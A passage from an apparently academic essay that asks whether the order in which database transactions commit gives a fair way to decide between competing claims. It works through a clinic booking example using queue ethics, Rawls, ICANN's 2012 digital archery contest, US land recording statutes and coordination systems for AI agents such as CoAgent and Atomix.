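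John and Millum argue that a queue can be fair in the same way as a lottery. They say a coin toss is fair because the allocator has no reason to expect one candidate to win rather than the other, and because no fixed characteristic of the candidates affects the result. Choosing whoever comes first in the alphabet may meet the first condition, if the allocator has not yet seen the names, but it fails the second because Ana would beat Ben every time. A queue can meet both conditions. John and Millum imagine hospital patients who press a bedside button when they want a nurse for something that isn't urgent. The staff cannot predict who will press first, and if everyone can reach the button easily, no patient has a lasting advantage.

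Some defenders of lotteries, including Broome, require the chances to be objectively equal, not just equal as far as the allocator can tell. John and Millum reply that coin tosses and arrivals are both ordinary physical events. If a coin can have an objective chance of one half, so can the order in which two people arrive. If neither can, then tossing a coin is unfair too, which they consider absurd.

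This shows that a queue could be as fair as a coin toss, but not that any actual queue is. The organiser of a queue has to check that advantages such as a faster internet connection, which can't affect a coin toss, don't affect the order. John and Millum accept that in practice such advantages often do. Patients with better access to medical care get onto transplant lists sooner, and people with limited mobility are slower to reach a physical queue. But lotteries have similar problems, since wealthy patients can join transplant lists in several places to improve their odds. The random priorities in YugabyteDB share this weakness, because a program that retries quickly gets extra draws.

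Queues can also express respect. John and Millum quote the geographer Stuart Corbridge, who watched poor women in rural eastern India wait for hours outside government offices while local political bosses walked straight in. Making everyone join the same line treats them as equals. This benefit depends on people seeing the line, but patients cannot see the order in which transactions commit.

### When a waiting list does harm

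Haustein and Jox describe a psychiatric day hospital for adolescents in Lausanne where first come, first served worked badly. The hospital has 18 places and can take about 25 patients a year, but it receives two to three times that many referrals. For some time it admitted patients in order of referral, and waits ranged from weeks to more than a year. Adolescents are harder to treat the longer they stay out of school, and being on the list made some families less likely to look for help elsewhere. Anyone who turned 18 while waiting lost their place. The list therefore favoured patients who were able to wait, and the patients the hospital never admitted had waited longer on average than those it admitted.

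Haustein and Jox propose last come, first served. Up to four weeks before a place becomes free, staff consider the patient with the most recent referral. Every patient then has the same chance at the moment of referral, and families find out quickly whether they need to look elsewhere. Haustein and Jox also considered drawing lots among everyone on the list whenever a place came free, but that would still have favoured patients who had waited longer, because they would have been in more draws. If two or three referrals arrive within a couple of weeks of each other, staff should compare the patients clinically and go by order only if they find no good reason to prefer one.

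Haustein and Jox acknowledge that the benefits are partly speculative. The proposal also depends on nobody timing a referral to coincide with a vacancy. Haustein and Jox would forbid staff from telling colleagues that a place is about to open, and they suggest that a doctor wait at least six months before referring the same patient again. A booking system would also need strict limits on repeat requests, because a software assistant could resubmit its request every second to remain the latest. The proposal does not support last-write-wins, because that rule takes a slot away from someone who already has it.

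Haustein and Jox recommend reconsidering a waiting list when some patients with a clear need will never be treated, the provider cannot fix the shortage, and staff cannot reliably grade patients' need or likely benefit. The clinic can distinguish an urgent referral from a routine check, so it has less reason to rely on order of arrival, whether that means taking the earliest or the latest patients first. But if Haustein and Jox are right about Lausanne, treating the latest arrivals first can be fairer than treating the earliest first, which would be surprising if waiting had much moral weight of its own.

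### Two results on queue design

Economists have studied how people respond to different queues, and some of their results strongly favour first come, first served. In Che and Tercieux (2023), in *Optimal Queue Design*, people arrive at random, and each gains

U(t) = V − C·t

from a service after waiting for a time t, where V is the value of the service and C is the cost of each unit of waiting. The designer decides who may join, who must leave, who goes next and what information people receive, but cannot force anyone to join or stay. The aim can be the customers' welfare, the provider's profit or any weighted mixture of the two. Under a mild condition on arrivals and service, one optimal design admits people until the line reaches a maximum length, follows order of arrival, and gives people no information except a recommendation to join or stay.

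The customers are identical, so their average wait is the same whatever order they are served in. The order therefore doesn't affect whether people join, but it does affect whether they stay. Under first come, first served, a person's place can only improve. A long wait also suggests that the line was longer at the start than the person assumed, but Che and Tercieux prove that the progress outweighs this bad news. If the provider picks people at random, a long wait only suggests that the crowd is large, and some people will give up. Che and Tercieux also find that every other rule does strictly worse than first come, first served in some situation.

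*The Curse of the First-in-first-out Queue Discipline* (Platz and Østerdal, 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion about a service that opens at a fixed time, such as a doctor's phone line in the morning. Identical callers choose when to ring and cannot queue before the line opens. They want to get through early and dislike being on hold. Of the rules that waste no capacity, first come, first served leaves callers worst off and last come, first served leaves them best off.

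Suppose 60 patients ring a surgery and each call takes a minute. Each patient loses one point for every minute between the surgery opening and getting through, plus two more for every minute on hold. Under first come, first served, Platz and Østerdal's equilibrium conditions imply that each patient loses 60 points, as many as by ringing after everyone else and getting through last. Under last come, first served, each loses 45. If the patients could agree to ring at one-minute intervals, they would lose an average of 30. First come, first served rewards early calls, so too many people ring early and wait on hold.

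The two results differ because the designers have different powers. Che and Tercieux's designer can turn people away and withhold information, and people don't choose when to arrive. In Platz and Østerdal's model, callers choose when to ring and the surgery must take every call. Che and Tercieux attribute earlier findings against first come, first served to such restrictions, particularly on the information people receive. Their result therefore gives little support to a clinic that releases its appointments at 8:00 and lets any number of assistants compete for them. Everyone has the same preferences in both models, so neither shows whether an urgent referral should change the order.

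### A test for commit order

The arguments for queues suggest four conditions under which committing first is a good reason to win:

- The people have similar claims, or the allocator cannot find out at a reasonable cost whether they do.
- They have roughly equal access to the queue.
- They can learn the rule before they take part.
- The order reflects how long they have waited.

Under first-committer-wins, Ana and Ben's case meets none of the four conditions. An urgent referral is a stronger claim than a routine check, and the clinic could easily ask about it. Access is unequal if Ana has a slower connection, and the bias against slow transactions would put her at a disadvantage every time she tried to book. The clinic never announced that the first commit wins. A "first come, first served" notice on its website would not have helped much, since most patients would take it to mean that the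 first person to ask gets the slot.

The fourth condition requires the clinic to decide when waiting begins. John and Millum discuss the same problem in intensive care, where the first patient could be the first to fall ill, reach the hospital or receive a diagnosis. Waiting has no moral weight of its own, so none of these has to be the correct starting point, and they advise choosing the one that best serves efficiency, equality and fairness. The time of the commit is a poor choice because it marks the end of an attempt to book. A better choice would be when the clinic first receives a patient's request, as long as the patient keeps that time after a failed attempt, as a restarted transaction can keep its timestamp under wound-wait.

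Many ordinary bookings would pass the test, or come close. Suppose two patients both need a routine check, use the same app over similar connections, and have read that the first completed booking gets the slot. Commit order is then about as fair as a coin toss. It costs the clinic nothing extra, and each patient gets an immediate answer. One patient may have waited only a few seconds longer than the other, so it hardly matters if that patient loses the slot. The conditions are also matters of degree. John and Millum point out that a bakery could hold a lottery among its customers every 20 minutes, but that serving them in turn is much more efficient. They suspect that such a gain in efficiency often justifies giving some customers a small advantage.

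### Digital archery

ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, tried to use timestamps instead of a lottery. In 2012 it accepted applications to run new endings for web addresses, such as ".security". It planned to evaluate the applications in batches if it received far more than 500, so it needed a way to decide which to evaluate first.

According to ICANN's *2011-12-08* (2011), a record of its board's decisions, random selection was the best option operationally. The board ruled it out because California law makes most lotteries illegal and opponents would probably sue. The board also decided that applying early would bring no advantage. Applicants who wanted an early batch would obtain a second timestamp after the application period closed. ICANN would rotate priority among the world's regions to offset any advantage for Europeans and North Americans.

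The contest became known as digital archery. According to FairWinds Partners, a consultancy, each applicant would pick a date and time in the near future and then have to obtain a timestamp as close as possible to it. In March, ICANN (2012) approved the contest as the fairest non-random method that allowed for regional diversity, but noted that some people had questioned whether it was sensible or fair.

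ICANN suspended the digital archery contest on 23 June, when about 20 per cent of applications had a timestamp. ICANN's *Digital Archery Suspended* (2012) reports that applicants had received unexpected results, and that an independent analysis found timestamps varying with network delays and with the way the system responded. A committee ended the contest for good four days after the suspension. ICANN's *Approved Resolution* (2012) gives both the technical problem and objections from the ICANN community as reasons.

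Digital archery satisfied one of the four conditions, since applicants could learn the rule in advance. Network delays made access unequal, but even without them there was a deeper problem. Hitting a target time has nothing to do with how long an applicant has waited, so the contest lacked the equalising effect of a queue. It also lacked the built-in impartiality of a draw.

ICANN proposed a draw after all in October, according to CDRinfo's *ICANN To Use A Lottery System For Prioritizing New gTLD Applications* (2012). It obtained permission from the California Department of Justice to hold a raffle, and drew paper tickets from bins in a Los Angeles hotel on 17 December. Under the rules in ICANN's *About the Draw*, a ticket cost $100, each application could have only one, and applicants could not trade their places. Applicants bought 1,766 tickets for 1,917 active applications, according to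 ICANN.

In the draw, ICANN used chance only to order applications of the same kind. Applications with a ticket came before those without one. Within each group, names in non-Latin scripts came first because ICANN had decided that they deserved priority.

According to *The Applicant Journey*, ICANN has kept the draw for its 2026 round, and ICANN (2026) reports more than 1,600 applications. The draw handles a bottleneck by setting the order in which ICANN processes applications. If two applicants want the same domain ending, only one can have it, and the *New gTLD Program Applicant Guidebook* provides a separate procedure for choosing between them. ICANN may give priority to an applicant that represents a community or hold an auction.

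## From a correct commit to a fair decision

Applicants objected to ICANN's archery contest, and ICANN had to answer them. If Ana complains about losing 15:00 to Ben, the clinic's manager might answer like this:

1. The booking system is serializable.
2. So the outcome is correct.
3. The outcome puts Ben first.
4. Whoever is first has the better claim.
5. So it is fair to Ana that Ben won.

The argument sounds reasonable because "correct", "first" and "fair" each have a technical meaning and an everyday one, and the manager switches from one to the other.

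Suppose the clinic uses first-committer-wins. That rule alone guarantees only snapshot isolation, but this time the result matches a serial order, so the manager can keep line 1, at least for this run.

### Correct or justified

If "correct" only means that the result matches some serial order, line 2 follows trivially from line 1. But a win for Ana would also have been correct, so the manager is entitled to say only that Ben's win was *a* correct outcome.

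Ana wants a justification, and if "correct" means "justified", line 2 no longer follows. The record would have been just as consistent if Ana had won, so its consistency gives the clinic no reason to prefer Ben. The manager could reply that both outcomes were justified, in the weak sense that the clinic was free to choose either. That may be right for two patients with equal claims, but applying it to Ana and Ben assumes that the clinic may disregard an urgent referral, which Ana disputes.

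### First in the serial order or first to arrive

In Kung and Robinson's optimistic method, a transaction's number fixes its place in the serial order, and the system assigns that number permanently only after validation succeeds. Ana's transaction tentatively holds number 2 during validation. When it fails, number 2 goes to the next transaction that succeeds, perhaps Cleo's booking for 16:00. Ana's attempt therefore has no place in the order, and Ben is ahead of her only because the order leaves her out.

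The serial order doesn't always follow the order of commits. Suppose Ana's assistant only adds a note to her file that 15:00 was free. It reads the slot at second 0 and commits the note at second 40, while Ben books the slot and commits at second 25. The two transactions write different items, so first-committer-wins lets both commit. Since Ana's assistant read the slot as free, her transaction must come before Ben's in the serial order, although Ben's committed 15 seconds earlier.

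The manager argues that Ben has the better claim because the outcome puts him first, but neither meaning of "first" makes both steps of the argument acceptable. The outcome puts Ben first in a serial order, and nothing supports the principle that whoever is first in that order has the better claim. The principle is appealing because of queues, where "first" means having arrived earlier. In that sense it is sometimes true, under the conditions that make a queue fair, but it is doubtful that Ben was first, because Ana's assistant contacted the clinic 20 seconds before his.

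*A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1971) discusses a similar gap between having an order and having a ranking of claims. Rawls requires principles of justice to order conflicting claims, and considers whether trial by combat would meet that requirement. A fight does put one claim ahead of the other, but Rawls objects that the order has to rest on relevant aspects of the people and their situation, independent of their capacity to intimidate and coerce.

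He illustrates this with two musicians from a book by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke the piano, and they disturb each other if they play on the same evening. Matthew would rather both played at once than neither, while Luke would rather neither played. Because Matthew has less to fear if they fail to agree, Braithwaite's theory of bargaining gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Rawls thinks something has clearly gone wrong. Ben threatened nobody, so the comparison with combat is unfair to him. But a fast assistant is as irrelevant to who needs a doctor as a tolerance for noise is to who should play.

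### Fair to a process or fair to a person

The manager may add that the database is fair, and a computer scientist might agree. In the theory of concurrent programs, fairness is a property of a system's runs, which are its possible histories. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) derives the dozen existing versions of fairness from a single pattern. The paper defines a task as a set of steps, such as all the steps that would book a slot for Ana. A task is enabled whenever one of its steps could happen next.

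- A run is weakly fair if every task that stays enabled from some point onwards happens infinitely often.
- A run is strongly fair if every task that keeps becoming enabled, even with interruptions, happens infinitely often.

Some computer scientists call the weak version "justice" and the strong one "compassion", which hardly discourages the manager's mistake.

Suppose the clinic releases one slot every morning forever. Ana's assistant requests it every day, but a faster assistant always gets it. Ana's booking is enabled each morning until the slot is taken, then disabled until the next day. Because her booking never stays enabled, the run is weakly fair even though Ana never sees a doctor. Strong fairness rules out this run, but it allows one in which Ana gets one slot in every thousand.

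Losing a single appointment can't violate either definition. Van Glabbeek and Höfner require only that a finite run not stop while some step is still possible, and once Ben holds 15:00, no step can book it for Ana. Programmers use the definitions to prove that something good eventually happens, such as a waiting process getting its turn. It is better for a database to starve nobody, but the manager's conclusion is about what the clinic owed Ana compared with Ben, and a guarantee against endless waiting doesn't involve that comparison.

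Researchers who study queues do compare people, though *Quantifying Fairness in Queuing Systems* (2008) still distinguishes fairness of the queue from fairness in general. Even within the queue, which order is fair depends on what one compares. In *Fair Queuing*, notes for a Harvard class, Dishaw describes a call centre with a 30-minute call at the front and nine 5-minute calls behind it. If the long call goes first, the others wait between 30 and 70 minutes. If it goes last, it waits 45 minutes and nobody else waits more than 40. The students compared how much longer each caller would still have to wait, so they moved the short calls ahead.

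Dishaw points out that one could compare total waits instead. If the long caller had already waited an hour and the others had just rung, going last would bring the long caller's total to 105 minutes, far more than anyone else's. For a good that runs out, as 15:00 does, Dishaw treats fair access to the good as the main issue, rather than fair sharing of the wait.

### Swapping the needs and delaying the commit

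In the original example, Ben commits at second 25 and Ana asks to commit at second 40. Two changes to it show what decides the winner under first-committer-wins.

In the swap test, Ben has the urgent referral and Ana has the routine check, but the timings stay the same. Nothing the rule compares has changed, so Ben still wins.

The delay test restores the original needs and delays Ben's commit by 20 seconds, as might happen if the network dropped a message. Ana's transaction now commits at second 40, because nobody else has committed a change to the slot while it was running, and Ben's aborts at second 45. Any delay of more than 15 seconds has this effect. In a database that blocks the second writer early, Ben's write at second 24 would have blocked Ana's at second 30, so his write would also have to be late for Ana to win.

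The table applies the same tests to two other rules. Under both, the clinic waits until second 60, when it has both requests.

| Rule | Original case | Needs swapped | Ben's commit delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-committer-wins | Ben | Ben | Ana |
| More urgent patient wins | Ana | Ben | Ana |
| Coin toss, which happens to favour Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |

Under first-committer-wins, Ben sees the doctor only if he commits first, whether he has an urgent referral or needs a routine check. Twenty seconds of network trouble is enough to change who gets seen. The manager therefore can't say that Ben won because he had the better claim.

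The tests don't prove that the rule is unfair. The coin toss ignores the swap too, and any decent rule should ignore some swaps. John and Millum mention a dermatologist who might fit in a golfing partner ahead of other patients. If swapping the patients' friendships with the doctor changed the winner, the rule would be at fault. The delay test also needs care, because a proper queue should respond when somebody actually arrives later. In this example, Ben's assistant begins at second 20 in both versions, and only the end of his transaction moves.

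### When a fair procedure makes its result fair

A more careful manager would drop the numbered argument. The manager might instead say that the result is fair because the procedure was fair, whether or not Ben's claim is better.

What Rawls calls pure procedural justice applies when there is no independent standard for the right result. If gamblers freely place fair bets and nobody cheats, the final division of the money is fair, whatever it is. Rawls contrasts this with a criminal trial, where there is an independent standard, that the court should convict the defendant only if he is guilty, but no procedure is certain to meet it. He calls that imperfect procedural justice. Perfect procedural justice requires both an independent standard and a procedure that is sure to meet it.

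Rawls also insists that the gamblers must actually have played. Almost any division of money could have come from some series of fair bets, so that possibility doesn't justify a division. Serializability guarantees only that the result matches one that some serial run could have produced. Even if a particular serial order would have been a fair way to choose between Ana and Ben, a matching result wouldn't show that the clinic had chosen that way.

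Whether the defence succeeds depends on the claims. For Ana and Ben, the clinic has an independent standard, medical urgency, so commit order could at best be an imperfect procedure. It would be a strange one, because it ignores urgency, while a trial at least considers evidence of guilt. If both patients want a routine check, urgency doesn't favour either of them, and commit order can resemble a fair bet as long as it meets the other conditions for a fair queue.

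Newey (2012) finds none of Rawls's three kinds of procedural justice satisfactory, and objects that the imperfect kind assumes an authoritative source of justice outside procedures. That objection is serious for a theory of political justice but matters less here, because the clinic presumably relies on doctors' judgments of urgency every day.

Rawls's warning against judging each change in isolation doesn't seem to help the manager. A system may be just as a whole even though Ana lost one appointment, but this one looks no better as a whole, because it would keep favouring Ben's faster assistant. Rawls is also writing about the basic institutions of a society. When a given stock of goods is to be divided among known individuals who didn't produce them, he considers it natural to go by desires and needs, and one free appointment is a case of that kind.

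### Consent, equal chances and finality

If the clinic had published its rule and Ana had accepted it, she would have little ground for complaint when the clinic applied it. She could still criticise the clinic for choosing that rule, and she may have had the stronger claim even if she had no right to have the decision reversed. Her acceptance would also count for less if no other clinic would take her.

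The database applies first-committer-wins to every patient's booking, but that isn't enough to make the rule fair. Rawls requires principles of justice to be public as well as universal, and he points out that everybody could follow a principle without this being widely known. This is the case with first-committer-wins, which hardly any patient has heard of.

Another defence is that Ana and Ben had equal chances beforehand, in John and Millum's sense that the allocator had no reason to expect either to win. A clinic may be in that position on the day it installs its booking system. If the clinic later learns from its log that some patients' assistants are always slow, the chances are no longer equal in this sense. And if patients have unequal claims, giving them equal chances disregards the stronger claim.

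Finality is useful because Ben can plan his afternoon around a confirmed booking. Rawls also wants principles of justice to be final. Once reasoning from them has reached a conclusion, people can't raise their interests again just because they dislike the result, since their interests were already given proper weight in the reasoning. A commit is final even though nobody has weighed Ana's interests. Finality is therefore a reason to keep Ben's booking after second 25, but it doesn't justify the way he got it.

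A fixed rule also limits discretion, and would stop the dermatologist from helping the golfing partner. But a rule that puts urgent referrals first would leave the receptionist no more discretion than first-committer-wins does. It would give some discretion to the referring doctors, who might exaggerate the urgency. If they marked nearly every referral urgent, the label would be a poor guide to need, and the case for commit order would be stronger.

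The most widely useful defence is that the clinic has no worthwhile information about the claims. Some information is too trivial to count. John and Millum imagine someone allocating a kidney who knows only that half of the well-matched patients have had a seasonal cold. That would be no reason to depart from waiting time. A clinic whose patients all want routine checks is in much the same position. But Ana's clinic could easily record her referral, so it is not in that position. If it leaves referrals out to protect privacy, it has to weigh privacy against the harm to patients like Ana.

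### An arbitrary winner can be a fair one

The clinic does not wrong everybody who loses by commit order. A result can be arbitrary, in the sense that the claims don't explain it, without being unfair. If Ana and Ben both want a routine check, nothing about their claims could explain why either should win, so any winner would be arbitrary in this sense, including the winner of a properly run lottery. One of them has to go without, which is disappointing but not unjust.

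An arbitrary choice becomes unfair when it overrides a stronger claim that the clinic could reasonably have considered, or when it repeatedly disadvantages the same people for reasons unrelated to their claims. Ana already has the first complaint, and she will also have the second if her assistant stays slow.

### Land records

Land sales are a harder case, because the order of entries in a register often does help decide who wins, and for good reasons. Suppose a dishonest seller sells a house to Ana on 1 March and again to Ben on 10 March. Both pay in full and receive deeds. Under the old common-law rule of "first in time, first in right", Ana owns the house because the seller had nothing left to sell to Ben.

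Every American state has a recording statute that modifies this rule. Kochan, in *Dealing with Dirty Deeds*, describes these statutes as deliberate exceptions to the principle that people can't sell what they no longer own. According to Stewart's *Underwriting Manual* (2005), they protect later buyers from secret sales and preserve an accessible history of each title. The main types are:

- **Race:** the first buyer to record a deed wins, even if that buyer knew about the other sale.
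- **Notice:** a later buyer who had no notice of the earlier sale wins, whoever records first.
- **Race-notice:** a later buyer wins only by having no notice and also recording first.

Stewart lists a fourth type, under which the earlier buyer wins by recording within a fixed period after the sale. In general, a deed already in the register counts as notice, whether or not the later buyer checked the register.

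| When the buyers record | Did Ben have notice when he bought? | Race | Notice | Race-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on 2 March, Ben on 12 March | yes, from the register | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ana on 12 March, Ben on 15 March | no | Ana | Ben | Ana |
| Ben on 12 March, Ana on 15 March | no | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Ben on 12 March, Ana on 15 March | yes, a neighbour told him | Ben | Ana | Ana |

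The first to record can therefore lose. If Ana records on 12 March and Ben had no notice, a notice statute gives the house to Ben. LawShelf's *Notice and Race Notice Jurisdictions* reaches the same result in a similar example. Under such a statute, as *Some Issues Raised by Alaska's Recording Act* explains, an earlier buyer who has not yet recorded loses the title as soon as an innocent later buyer receives a deed. Ana lost hers on 10 March, and recording two days later couldn't restore it. If Ben had heard about Ana's purchase from a neighbour, recording first would help him only under a race statute.

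Texas law explicitly separates the order of recording from the question of ownership. *Tex. Local Gov't Code Section 193.001*, as published by Public.Law, requires county clerks to record documents about the same property in the order they are filed and to note the date and time of filing. But Texas has a notice statute. UTCLE's *Notice*, a set of slides for lawyers, presents the relevant standard from the State Bar of Texas' *Texas Title Examination Standards*, which guide the examiners who check who owns a property. Examiners should not presume that the order of filing establishes priority of right, or that an unrecorded document ranks below a recorded one. The critical date for a deed is the date of its delivery, which, as UTCLE notes elsewhere, the deed itself normally omits.

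Under this rule, a court still needs the clerk's accurate timestamps to establish whether Ben could have found Ana's deed in the register on 10 March. The order of filing is evidence about notice, and the statute determines its legal effect. A clinic could likewise use its commit log as a reliable record of when each request came in and which booking took effect, without using it to decide who ought to have the appointment.

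Recording first can also count in a buyer's favour because it warns everyone else of the purchase. Kochan defends the statutes partly on the ground that buyers are responsible for recording their deeds and searching the register. If Ana had recorded her deed on 1 March, Ben could have found it and kept his money. A quick commit at the clinic gives other patients no comparable benefit, and no patient has a duty to commit quickly.

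A pure race statute would make the examiner's work easiest, since the examiner could decide between two buyers from the register alone. It would also reward a buyer who knew about the earlier sale but recorded first, and Kochan reports that very few states have such a statute. When both buyers are innocent, he accepts that the law can declare only one winner, and points out that the loser can still sue the seller. He also proposes an online service where buyers could announce a purchase immediately, so that fewer people would buy without notice of an earlier sale.

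The Texas approach makes ownership less certain because a buyer can't rely on the register alone. An unrecorded deed may still prevail against a buyer who knew about it or should have made inquiries. If the clinic let a stronger claim displace a committed booking, Ben would face similar uncertainty. He couldn't safely take the afternoon off work until the clinic had finished deciding.

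## AI agents that commit for different people

Ben would have to wait even longer for certainty if AI agents made the bookings. A database transaction usually lasts milliseconds. According to *CoAgent*, an agent's transaction lasts seconds to minutes because the language model has to reason between steps, and some agents work for hours or days. Agents also read widely before they act, for example by searching a whole collection of files, so their transactions conflict more often.

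Agents often make changes that a system cannot keep private until the commit or undo after an abort. A change to a running server takes effect immediately, and a database cannot take back an email sent to a patient. Even where the classical methods work, locks make other agents wait for minutes, and optimistic control discards minutes of paid computation whenever a check fails.

*CoAgent* describes a conflict between two agents on a server cluster. A faulty update has left three services running a bad version of their software, and agent A lists them to repair. Agent B has to prepare a trial copy of one of these services, which will later handle a small share of the traffic. B reads the bad version at 4.5 seconds and creates its copy at 6.1 seconds. A then repairs the three services on its list, which it made before the copy existed. Both agents report success, but the copy still runs the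 bad version.

Either serial order would have prevented this. If A had gone first, B would have copied a repaired service. If B had gone first, A would have found the copy and repaired it too. Unlike Ana and Ben, whoever sent these agents would be content with either order.

### A serial order fixed at launch

The system in *CoAgent* gives each agent a rank at launch. The agents run at the same time, but the result must match running them one after another in order of rank. Four mechanisms make this possible:

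- When an agent reads an item, the system shows it the writes of agents ranked before it and hides those of agents ranked after it.
- If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the system notifies the later one. Its language model judges whether the change affects its plan and redoes only the steps that depended on the old value.
- Every tool that changes something reversible comes with an inverse. A tool that deletes a database, for instance, saves a copy first. If an earlier-ranked agent's write arrives late, the system can undo the later-ranked writes and put them all in the right order.
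- Some tools have no inverse, such as those that send external mail or make a payment. The system refuses such a call until every earlier-ranked agent has committed.

In symbols, let σⱼ be the rank of agent j. A read of item o by agent j returns

M(o, σⱼ)

which is the value that results from taking o's initial state and applying, in order of rank, every write so far by agents with rank σⱼ or lower. This value can change later, because an earlier-ranked agent may still write to o, and that is when the notifications come in.

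The ranks also ensure that the agents eventually stop. Suppose x and y both start at 8, one agent must set x to half of y, and another must set y to half of x. If each agent reacted to every change by the other, they would keep halving the values forever. With ranks, notifications go only from earlier to later agents. The first agent sets x to 4, the second sets y to 2, and both stop. With the ranks reversed, y ends at 4 and x at 2. *CoAgent* counts either result as a success.

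### Results against locking and optimistic control

To test the system, *CoAgent* takes five tasks from a benchmark of office work and five from a benchmark of server repair. The tasks in these benchmarks do not conflict with one another, so the researchers wrote a second task to clash with each of the ten. They ran each pair ten times under every method.

Without coordination, only 13 per cent of runs ended correctly. The new system was almost as accurate as running the agents one at a time (within about 5 per cent), finished 1.4 times as fast, and used 1.15 times as many tokens (the units of text that determine a language model's cost). Locking was only 1.04 times as fast as the same baseline and averaged 0.81 deadlocks per run. Optimistic control ran at 0.93 times the baseline speed and used 1.83 times as many tokens, because it aborted an agent in most runs.

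The trial-copy example shows where the time goes.

| Method | Time | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | yes |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | no |
| Locking | 53.1 s | yes |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 s | yes |
| CoAgent's ranks and notifications | 32.8 s | yes |

Under locking, the agents deadlocked after about 16 seconds, and agent B had to start again. Under optimistic control, B discarded about 32 seconds of work. Under the new system, B received a notification when A repaired the service, saw that only the copy's software version was wrong, and corrected it with one command, finishing 6.4 seconds after A's change.

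These are good results for agents with shared or compatible goals. But a run counted as correct if it matched either serial order, so a system that put the same agent first in every run could get a perfect score.

### What the launch rank decides

Suppose Ana's assistant has rank 1 and Ben's has rank 2. Both read the slot as free, and Ben's assistant writes his name at second 24. When Ana's assistant writes hers at second 30, the system places her write before Ben's and tells his assistant that the slot was Ana's. Ben's assistant withdraws its booking, and Ana gets the appointment. If the clinic has marked its confirmation email as irreversible, the system holds Ben's email until Ana's assistant commits, so he does not receive a false confirmation.

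If the ranks are reversed, Ana's assistant learns soon after second 24 that Ben has the slot, and drops its plan. Ben's confirmation can go out as soon as his assistant commits, because no earlier-ranked agent is still running. An agent with a low rank number therefore gets the contested item and also waits less time before taking any irreversible action.

Rank now decides the winner instead of commit order. Delaying Ben's commit by 20 seconds changed the winner under first-committer-wins, but it makes no difference here. Swapping the patients' medical needs makes no difference either, so the winner still doesn't depend on the claims themselves. The rule does remove the bias against slow assistants, which is an improvement for Ana if her connection is poor.

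The guarantee also depends on a condition that fails when two assistants compete for one appointment. *CoAgent* assumes that an agent succeeds if it runs alone from a suitable starting state, and requires every serial order to give each agent such a state. The trial-copy example meets this requirement, but the clinic example does not, because whichever assistant goes second starts with 15:00 already taken and cannot book it. The paper classes this kind of failure as "one of specification, not of concurrency".

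That is a reasonable division of labour, since no method of ordering writes can create a second appointment. But it is hard to say whose specification is at fault. Ana and Ben each gave their assistant an instruction that makes sense by itself. The two instructions conflict only when combined, and nobody wrote them together. The clinic could repair the specification by asking both assistants to accept the next free appointment if 15:00 is taken. Both assistants would then succeed in every serial order, as long as the clinic had another appointment, and the rank would decide only who had to wait.

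If one person launches both agents, any rank will do, and *CoAgent* gives no grounds for assigning one rank rather than another. When the agents act for different people, the rank decides who gets what, so it needs a justification that the proof of serializability cannot provide. Ranking by launch time is an obvious option and would favour Ana by 20 seconds, but it is easy to exploit. Someone could launch an assistant at midnight, keep the first rank all day, and hold up everyone else's irreversible calls until that assistant committed.

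Still, the design puts the decision in one place, before any agent starts work. The proof holds for every ranking, so the clinic could rank urgent referrals first without weakening the guarantee, as it could with priorities in Polaris.

The clinic would also have to trust Ben's assistant to give up the booking. The proof assumes that a notified agent judges correctly whether the change matters to its plan. In 5 of 100 test runs, the agent misjudged this. At the clinic, the correct repair would mean that Ben loses the appointment, so an assistant with strict instructions to book 15:00 might handle the notification worse than the agents in the tests did.

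### Holding back what cannot be undone

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on when an agent's effects may become permanent. In its example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. If the flight falls through, the agent can cancel the hotel, perhaps for a fee, but it cannot unsend the email. Atomix lets reversible actions take effect immediately and cancels them if the transaction aborts. It holds irreversible ones, such as the email, until the commit. A third class, such as changes to local files, can wait in a buffer.

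Each transaction has a number called an epoch, which fixes its place in the order. Once the agent has finished its calls, Atomix seals the transaction, so that nothing can be added, and checks whether earlier work might still interfere. If e(T) is the epoch of transaction T, then T may commit only if

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every resource r that T read or may change

A resource's frontier reaches e only after every transaction with an epoch below e has finished with that resource. Suppose Ana's transaction has epoch 1 and Ben's has epoch 2. Ben's is ready at second 25 but must wait for Ana's. When Ana's commits at second 40, the slot that Ben's assistant read as free has changed, so Ben's transaction aborts. Atomix then makes Ben's assistant start again, whereas CoAgent would have it repair its plan.

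Mohammadi and colleagues tested the gate on emails that an agent should not send, because a tool had failed, a read had gone stale, or the transaction had to abort for some other reason. Atomix blocked all 500 of these emails and delivered all 500 valid emails in a parallel test. A method that acts immediately and compensates afterwards let through 400 of the 500 invalid emails. Two other methods also blocked all 500, but needed more code for each tool. The result depends on correct labels. When the researchers mislabelled the email tool, 300 invalid emails went out.

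Ben can therefore rely on any confirmation he receives, which is worth a short wait, but this doesn't mean that he should have lost to Ana. Mohammadi and colleagues write that epochs "encode ordering, not identity". The epoch contains no information about the referral, and a system that numbered Ben's transaction first would hold back Ana's email just as reliably.

In one test of Atomix, several agents work on the same retail order, and some try to cancel it while others try to change the delivery address. With four agents and no protection, about five conflicting changes per run went through. With Atomix, none did in 100 runs. The test checks that incompatible changes do not both take effect, so the score would be the same whether the order was cancelled or sent to the new address.

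When agents act for different principals, compensation also raises the question of who pays for it, for example when a hotel charges a fee to cancel the loser's reservation. Mohammadi and colleagues count such fees as a residue of the abort and report them to the operator. A traveller who lost a room to someone else's earlier epoch might reasonably object to paying the fee as well. Compensation is also incomplete if a transaction has two irreversible effects and the second fails after the first has gone out, because Atomix can record what happened but cannot undo the first effect.

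Atomix leaves judgments about meaning to a check that the operator can add before the commit. The clinic could use it to refuse a routine booking whenever an urgent request was waiting. The check would need access to both Ana's request and Ben's transaction, and someone would have to write the rule.

### Valid authority on both sides

Perhaps a system could choose between claimants by checking what entitles each agent to act. *When AI Agents Commit* comes closest to this approach. Its example is an agent that orders supplies after reading the stock level, a supplier's certificate, the company's spending policy and a manager's approval. Any of these may change while the agent is reasoning. If the stock level were part of the transaction, a database would detect a change in it, but the certificate, policy and approval are often stored in other systems.

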